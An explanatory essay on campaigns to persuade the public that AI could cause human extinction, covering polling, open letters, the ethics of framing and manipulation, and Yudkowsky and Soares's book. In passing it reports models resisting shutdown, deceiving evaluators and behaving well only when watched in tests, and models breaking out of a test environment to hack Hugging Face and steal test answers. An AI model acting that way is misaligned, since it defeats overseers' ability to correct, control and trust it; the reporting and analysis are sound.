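# Persuading the public that AI could end humanity: campaigns, methods and ethics

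## What AI risk advocates ask people to believe, and how persuasion can be judged

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future from humans. Since 2023 a growing number of people have tried to convince the public, politicians and their own friends that this risk is real and urgent. Some work at AI companies or universities, others run campaign groups, and many are volunteers. They have signed open letters, published a book, briefed lawmakers, resigned in public and gone on hunger strike.

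Campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI are hard to judge because there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability. Informed people's estimates of that probability, which they call P(doom), range from well under 1% to near certainty. A measured tone understates the danger if the high estimates are right, but campaigners are frightening many people over a very small risk if the low ones are.

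### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the case for worry go roughly like this:

1. Developers may build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
2. Its goals may not be ours. Developers do not write a modern system's aims into it line by line. They train it by rewarding outputs they like, and the result may be a system that pursues something which merely went along with the reward.
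3. People may be unable to correct it. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and keeps its goal, so such a system has a reason to resist shutdown or retraining. If it is more capable than its overseers, it may succeed.
4. Extinction could result. This requires no malice, only a system that wants resources or freedom from interference more than it wants people alive.

Some evidence supports the early steps. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a polling report that also outlines the debate, cites measurements in which the length of tasks AI can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also cites controlled tests in which leading models deceived their evaluators or sabotaged instructions to shut down. Researchers have not yet solved how to make AI systems shut down reliably. Advocates worry that failures that are manageable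 in a test will become intolerable once people put such systems in charge of critical infrastructure, defence or the development of their own successors.

But no experiment can demonstrate the last step of the argument, and sceptics reject different steps. Some expect AI's capabilities to level off, or expect it to remain a tool without aims of its own. Others accept that models misbehave in staged tests but expect developers to fix the faults as they appear, as engineers did with aircraft. Still others accept that people could seriously lose control of AI but doubt that this would kill everyone, because extinction is much harder to bring about than catastrophe.

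People who find every step plausible can still reach very different estimates of the overall risk. If someone gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If they give each step 90%, it is about 66%. This method can mislead, because splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower the product when people don't raise their estimate for each step enough to compensate, and they seldom do. It also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a group of people using AI to make a pathogen.

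Most Americans seem to have that other route in mind. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on September 30, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI doing the harm. So someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may never have considered the four steps above.

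### Belief, concern and action

Advocates want listeners to believe the danger is real, to be concerned about it and to act on it, but achieving one of these does not ensure the others. Pollsters call concern "salience", meaning how high people rank an issue among their other worries. The action is usually a campaign's specific request, or "ask", such as a signature, a treaty or a pause (a halt to developing the most capable systems, usually until stated safety conditions are met).

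What advocates ask of people depends on the audience. A lawmaker can vote for a bill without being personally worried about AI, but needs to know that voters will not punish the vote. An engineer at an AI company may have believed the argument for years and only need to decide what to do about it. Friends and relatives are mostly new to the argument. Members of the general public can do little individually, and their influence depends on how many of them agree and how politicians interpret that number.

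Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top issues, according to a poll that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have ranked AI highly for some other reason.

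Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. It also found that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39%.

Jain argues that people can expect extinction and still give it low priority because a danger stays theoretical until they see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares this to abortion, where ending Roe v. Wade polled badly beforehand, but the polls barely indicated how strongly opinion would shift once it was overturned. Other explanations are less flattering. Telling a pollster that extinction is "likely" is easy, and some respondents may mean little by it. Others may expect it in a distant century or believe that nothing they do will matter, in which case ranking inflation first is sensible. The poll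 doesn't distinguish between these groups, and a campaigner would need to say something different to each.

The share of people who believe AI could destroy humanity depends on the question and on which answers are counted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, in which 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Later that month, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A campaigner could therefore cite 17%, 37% or 63% from the Politico poll, depending on how many of its answers are added together, or 73% from Quinnipiac.

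The difference between those numbers and June's 27% is weak evidence of a trend, because the wording and the news both changed. Repeating the same question gives better evidence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years of warnings seem to have raised concern among liberals but not among conservatives.

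How important voters say AI is also depends on the question. AI did much better when respondents could name as many important issues as they liked than it did in The Argument's top-two question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote and 85% counted the economy. In a different ranking, described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI came 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more over the year than any other. Senior congressional aides seem to have judged voters' priorities about right. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' survey of them, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI and data centers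 to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters acted on AI even though the issue had hardly any salience. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. On the same day, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters in these contests had a concrete question about a nearby building, which they could answer with one mark on a ballot without ranking AI above the price of food.

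Very little of that was about extinction. Voters talked about electricity bills, water and "soulless" buildings where nobody works. In Mills's account, a Democratic adviser heard a general anger that the world was spinning out of people's control. Campaigners on existential risk can see those 40 results as a sign of potential allies or as a distraction, but they cannot honestly cite them as evidence that they have persuaded voters about extinction.

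### How wording changes support for a ban

The same trouble affects the policy questions, whose results are used more in political argument. On June 10–11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same voters preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

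An earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% of 2,000 adults want superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who never want the technology with people who want it once it meets those conditions. Respondents first read short definitions of the key terms, which probably made their answers better informed but less like what the public would say unprompted. The institute campaigns on the issue and uses the phrase "clear mandate" in its summary.

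| Poll | What respondents could choose | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI "never" and "not until proven safe", added together | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico poll), September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
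| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, one of four options on pace | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The top and bottom rows come from the same survey. The two proposals differ somewhat, but the larger difference is that the question that drew 82% agreement offered no alternative, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster reads them out. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

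Americans' views on the pace of AI development are fairly stable across polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. Slowing down was the most popular option in Quinnipiac's poll, at 47%, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Most Americans want a slower pace and binding rules, and will accept a ban if the only alternative is nothing. An advocate of a pause who cites only the 63%, or an opponent who cites only the 21%, gives the audience a true figure but a false picture of public opinion.

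### Informing, persuading, framing and manipulating

Is quoting the 63% manipulation, or ordinary advocacy? Answering that takes some definitions.

Informing someone means giving them true and relevant information so that they have it, while persuading them means aiming to change their mind. The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas define rational persuasion strictly, and McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* adopts their definition with small changes. Person A rationally persuades person B of something when A brings B to accept it only by giving B reasons, B accepts it because B recognises some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. A speaker who gives good reasons but also plays ominous music does not meet this definition, because the speaker is not using only reasons.

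Framing is choosing which true aspects of a matter to stress, which changes how much weight people give them. The standard example is a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients who hear the survival rate are more likely to agree. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) has a good reply to defenders of deliberate framing, who argue that choosing the more effective description is harmless because the surgeon has to use one or the other. Passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

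Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do it. The encyclopedia groups the proposed definitions into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though anyone can see them happening. The second defines it as trickery, which covers false beliefs and misplaced emotions but has trouble with peer pressure, which need not fool anyone. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out deception that involves no pressure. A workable definition has to draw on all three: manipulation is influence that works by deceiving listeners or getting round their judgement, rather than by offering reasons. Guilt and social pressure count as manipulation when they replace reasons, because a listener's wish to be liked has no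 bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Here is one finding about AI, put in four ways:

- Informing: "In controlled tests, some advanced AI models have sabotaged instructions to shut down."
- Persuading: "Some advanced models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests, and researchers still have no reliable way to prevent it. Companies should solve that before they build anything more powerful."
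- Framing: "AI companies are building machines they may not be able to switch off."
- Manipulating: "AI is already refusing to let us switch it off. If you love your children, you'll sign this tonight."

The framed sentence is defensible, and so is the optimistic version, "Safety tests are catching AI faults early," though each leaves out what the other stresses. Framing overlaps with informing and persuading, since both involve choosing what to emphasize, and campaigners have run experiments to learn which emphasis moves people most. The manipulative sentence omits that the refusals happened in tests, which makes a laboratory result look like an emergency. It also presents signing as proof of parental love and uses a deadline to stop people from checking the claim.

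Fear alone does not make a message manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs frighten people and tell them little they did not know, yet few would call the pictures manipulative. On one influential version of the trickery view, which the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, a speaker manipulates someone by trying to give them an emotion that does not fit the situation. The smoking pictures pass this test because smoking is known to cause lung cancer. The test cannot settle whether it is manipulative to terrify people about AI, because whether terror fits depends on P(doom), which is itself in dispute.

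Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on the speaker's own judgment or on the facts. Some say a speaker manipulates people by offering a reason the speaker considers bad, or by encouraging an emotion the speaker considers unfitting. Others say the reason or emotion must actually be faulty. A campaigner who sincerely but wrongly expects extinction by 2035 may therefore be manipulating thousands of people under the second view, though not under the first. Nobody can currently apply the factual standard to AI extinction, so it makes sense to assess the speaker's honesty separately from the damage an error would cause.

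### The four tests

Four questions follow from this, and they apply to every campaign, from open letters to hunger strikes. They apply equally to the other side, which includes Leading the Future, a political network that Mills says launched in 2025 with about $100 million in backing from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder.

Under the speaker's standard, sincere speakers believe a claim as strongly as they state it. Someone whose own P(doom) is 10% and who tells a crowd that AI will kill them all fails this test, even if the cause is good. Calibrated communication is stricter. It means stating a claim with the confidence the speaker's evidence supports, which a sincere but overconfident person does not do. Listeners also judge sincerity. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings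 were marketing meant to make the products look powerful.

Theories of hidden influence supply the test of openness, which is whether the speaker's reasons, aims and funding are in plain view. Hiding an aim matters because people check a claim harder when they know what the speaker wants from them. A group that seeks a worldwide halt to AI development but talks to parents only about chatbots and homework may fail this test without saying anything false. The test also applies to polls. The AI Policy Institute published its full question wording with its results, so outsiders can see that support for its ban varies by 42 points.

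The test closest to rational persuasion is whether a method respects the listener's judgement by offering reasons the listener can check. Hardly anyone can check a claim about superintelligence directly, but a speaker can lay out the steps in the reasoning so that listeners can see where to disagree, and say which steps rest on experiments and which on argument. Appeals to expert authority are harder to judge. The fact that leading scientists are worried is some reason for concern, but an honest speaker also mentions that other leading scientists aren't worried.

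Persuasion also has to be judged by its consequences, separately from whether it is manipulative, because a perfectly honest message can do harm if it is wrong or reaches people who can do nothing about it. If the danger is small and the campaigns succeed anyway, those harmed include patients waiting for drugs that AI would have helped to find, most of whom will never have heard the argument. If the danger is large and the warnings are too timid, everyone suffers. Fear does harm in either case. A senator who hears the case for alarm can draft a bill, but a worried fifteen-year-old may only lose sleep, which is one reason it matters whether a message includes a request its audience can carry out.

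This last test should not overrule the others. To someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two, a small exaggeration that wins a pause looks well worth it. But anyone who believes the risk is large enough can reason the same way, including people who are badly wrong, and listeners can't tell which exaggerations come from the well-informed. Exaggeration also damages advocates' credibility, which is already limited, since a quarter of the public already tends to hear a sales pitch when AI leaders warn of extinction.

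## From private caution to open letters, 2014 to 2026

Before 2023, most people who worried about extinction from AI did not try to tell the public, partly out of embarrassment. They wrote for one another, trained researchers, advised a few officials and took jobs inside AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the subject respectable in some universities, but elsewhere it sounded like science fiction, and so did the idea of building a superintelligent system. Sam Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI, recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that in 2014 people were "afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start such a project.

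But many of the quiet ones also thought that publicity would do harm, and they had arguments for this.

### The case against telling everyone

One argument, popular in effective altruism, was that ideas lose their details as they spread. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, ranked ways of spreading an idea by how much of its nuance survives. A forwarded email, for example, preserves a message better than children whispering it round a circle.

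Applied to AI, the argument needs three premises. The first is that the case for worry is a chain of steps, and what anyone should do about it depends on the details. The second is that headlines and slogans convey the conclusion without the steps. The third is that people who have absorbed a garbled version are harder to reach afterwards than people who have heard nothing. If all three are true, advocates should stick to books and long conversations, and accept slow growth.

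The last premise looks weakest because it assumes that people will hear nothing about AI unless worried researchers tell them. By 2023 they had already encountered it through ChatGPT, several Terminator films and AI companies' publicity. Some messages also keep their meaning better than others when shortened. Supporters of a pause argued that "align AI" means little to someone unfamiliar with the field, while "pause AI" is hard to misunderstand.

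Another worry was that the issue would become partisan. The first famous people to take up an obscure issue may tie it to their party. Once voters treat an opinion as a sign of party loyalty, sharing it hurts politicians on the other side, and advocates can't easily undo this. One American campaigner for a pause said the nightmare was Donald Trump endorsing it, after which his opponents would find caution distasteful overnight.

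YouGov's polling fits this worry to some extent, with concern rising among liberals since 2023 and hardly changing among conservatives. Nobody knows how much of that gap the campaigns caused, and an industry this rich would have ended up in party politics without them.

The most uncomfortable argument was that warnings attract builders:

1. Anyone who warns about AI has to explain that it could become enormously powerful.
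2. Listeners grasp the power more easily than the reasons why people might fail to control it.
3. Some of those who grasp only the power conclude that they, or their country, should get it first.
4. A few of them have the money or the talent to try.

If all four hold, people who warn about AI may bring the danger closer.

### Did warnings help to create OpenAI?

In early 2023 Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a researcher who has warned for two decades that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human in all areas) could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the London laboratory DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

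Altman's post is poor evidence for its strongest claim. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) points out that the post can be read as trolling. In it, Altman added that Yudkowsky, who had said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation, might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. "More than anyone else" is also hard to believe. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, helped build in 2012, surely drew more researchers to the field than any essay about its dangers.

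There is better evidence for the narrower claim that warnings influenced OpenAI's founders. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book the year before. In December 2015 the two men and several colleagues announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. This is step 3 of the argument, and the founders had what step 4 requires.

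It is much less clear that this made things worse. Google already owned DeepMind and would have carried on. Some people who accept the whole story still think the outcome was good, because otherwise the same technology would have come from companies whose leaders had never thought about the danger. Yudkowsky disagrees. Who is right depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of OpenAI and how much safer its founders' worries made it, and nobody knows either.

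The episode also doesn't support keeping quiet in public. The warnings reached Altman and Musk through a dense philosophical book, long essays and private conversation, the high-fidelity methods that cautious advocates preferred. Most members of the public cannot found an AI laboratory, so if the episode offers a lesson, it is about briefing billionaires, who can.

There is even less evidence that warnings attracted money during the years of mass publicity. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. That seems right, though such an effect would be hard to detect. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute,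 which organised two of the four letters below.

### Which messages Karnofsky thought risky

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that warnings about AI could attract people to build it, but he did not conclude that everyone should stay silent. In early 2023 he described how a well-meant conversation goes wrong. Someone tries to convince a friend that powerful AI may come soon and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend takes in only that it may come soon, which is easier to understand, and goes off to help the right people build it first.

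Karnofsky called this the competition frame, in which what matters is who wins. In the caution frame, a race could ruin everybody, including the winner. He wrote that he had seen the story play out in several significant cases, but he would not describe them. He worried most about national security officials, who think much more about falling behind other countries than about dangers that all countries share.

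He thought it risky to tell people that AI is important and imminent without giving the rest of the argument. He also thought it risky to call AI dangerous without explaining how, or while focusing on the risks that are easiest to picture. Calling AI dangerous suggests that it is powerful, which can start the same race. Vague fear can also fade too early. If developers train away the obvious misbehaviour, people may decide the problem is solved, even though a capable system could have learned to misbehave only where nobody would catch it.

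Karnofsky preferred messages that give listeners a reason to slow down. He wanted people to hear that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended) would threaten the people who built it as well as their rivals, that good behaviour in tests may be deceptive, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it. He also wanted people to admire research on misalignment, so that talented scientists would choose to work on it. He hoped listeners would be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, a demanding standard that few open letters could help them meet.

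### Four open letters

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 weakened the case for silence, because hundreds of millions of people could now see that AI was powerful. Four months later the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Early signers included Musk, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Over 30,000 people eventually signed.

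No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter got the subject into newspapers around the world. In the following week, pollsters found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. Another team that repeated the poll found 51%. There was no matching poll from the week before the letter, so nobody can tell whether it changed any minds or people already held these views.

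In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. Its single sentence calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

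The organisers explained their purpose in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed. They said that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that a short text might get them talking. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes more of the preamble, including the aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned. A professor who privately worries about extinction may say nothing because she expects her colleagues to laugh. Once she sees their names on a list, and knows that they can see hers, she can speak, even though the statement contains no argument.

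The statement seems to have influenced politicians too. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the idea of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had read the statement aloud to the parliament that September. ChatGPT and the pause letter deserve some of the credit, and no one can separate their effects from the statement's. By Karnofsky's standard, the statement was also risky, because it tells readers that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons without explaining how.

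### Why some Americans disagreed with the 2023 statement

In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. The researchers then showed it to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
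| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common complaint was that other threats, such as pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, were worse than AI. The organisers had invited this response by comparing AI to the first two. Some of these respondents may have favoured action on AI without considering it as serious as those threats. Younger respondents raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% against 28%), though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

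Very few people dismissed the idea as science fiction, though fear of that reaction had kept many researchers quiet for years. The "not yet" group set the matter aside because today's AI could not kill everyone, whereas advocates want to act before it can. All these numbers may misstate people's real reasons, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion and produce a reason when a pollster asks.

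### From extinction to a prohibition, and then to "pacing"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the more than 50,000 signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the American left and right, which is some evidence against the fear that publicity would make the issue partisan. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the prohibition.

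Employees of the leading AI companies published the fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The signers wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then happen too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development.

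The workers want the option of a pause, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so none will stop first without some way to check on its rivals.

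The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The first-day list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The signers were a small share of the companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count from the first evening, when they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers whom nobody had approached. Still, the claim that "AI workers want the option to slow down" rests on the signatures of about one in 25 of them, and senior researchers are heavily overrepresented among the signers.

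The letter's immediate effects were more statements. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and Axios reported that Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development. A week later, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

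Opponents of restrictions have also used open letters. Willison describes one dated July 24, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, defending open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). OpenAI later signed this letter as well. The texts of the two letters don't contradict each other, but a government would find it much harder to pace models that anyone can copy.

### Why short statements are easier to sign

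A person who signs a letter is agreeing to all of it, so every extra claim reduces the number of people who will sign. Suppose a letter makes five claims and each would put off one potential signer in five. If the objections are independent, about 33% of potential signers (0.8⁵) will sign, compared with 80% for a letter with one claim. In practice objections overlap, so the loss is smaller.

This is clearer from who signed than from the number of signatures, because the Future of Life Institute opened its letters to everyone, while the other two letters were for experts and company employees.

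| Letter | What signers ask for | Signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Over 30,000 | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Over 350 at launch | All three |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Over 50,000 | None |
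| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI later | Over 1,300 | Amodei |

The heads of the laboratories signed when the text required no immediate action from them. The May 2023 statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. People could agree with that whether they put the risk at 2% or 90%, and whether they wanted a worldwide ban or a bigger safety team. Altman signed it, and OpenAI could go on building larger models without contradicting it, which it did.

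Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He thinks the 2026 letter conceded too much to get its signatures. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objects that the phrase "to realize AI's potential" presents a threat to everyone's life as a good thing that needs some extra care. He suspects that the public will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while signers can tell themselves that it covers machines replacing humanity. Engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, he says, would not begin a joint statement with how much it could improve people's commutes.

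Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous and thinks this was correct, because a blunter letter would have lost the signers who made it matter. He is probably right that it would have lost them. But the letter is not very open, since readers can't tell from it how many of the signers fear extinction. The comments some of them added show how much they differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival depends on slowing down together, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment, so readers have only the signatures of the others to go on.

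### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics in 2023 complained instead that attention to extinction came at the expense of people AI was already harming. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that June, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords took a similar position, without ruling out catastrophe. The article adds a complaint from the global South that rich countries' fear of future suffering lets them ignore existing suffering.

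Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as a causal chain. Talk of extinction supposedly raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. This would leave less attention for biased algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt several of these links. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did academics and politicians with no product to sell, and extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

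Researchers can test the objection if it is about what ordinary people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

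Reading about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

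One result pointed towards distraction. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some results will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third study, which had 4,800 participants, the rating instead rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. So a modest effect of this kind is possible but unlikely.

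The experiments do not fully answer the objection. Participants responded straight after reading a few headlines, which is not much like following three years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, without having to choose between them. Governments do have to choose. A parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing must pick between deepfakes and extinction, for example, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study committees. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals, but says that they leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

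## The book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the dispute over certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published on September 16, 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill every human being and that governments should ban its development worldwide. They could write more freely than they could have in an open letter, which has to suit everyone who signs it. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did mostly technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning about the danger.

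Many of the book's sharpest critics also worry about extinction. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how certain anyone can justifiably be, and about whether people who are less certain should use the book's language.

### What the title means

The title is a conditional claim about superintelligence, the "it" that someone builds. The full sentence in the book adds the condition that it is built with anything remotely like today's techniques and understanding. MIRI (2025) reprints that sentence and the next one, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

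Someone can accept all of this and still have a low P(doom). A person who sees a 20% chance that anyone will build superintelligence under those conditions, and is certain that everyone would then die, has a P(doom) of 20% from this route. The journalist Kelsey Piper takes roughly this position in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She accepts the claim in the book's title for a fully general superintelligence, but bets that the companies won't manage to build one.

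Yudkowsky and Soares offer readers little of this comfort. They expect someone to build superintelligence eventually, though they don't say when. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls MIRI's staff cagey about their own P(doom) and guesses it is between 95% and 99%. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

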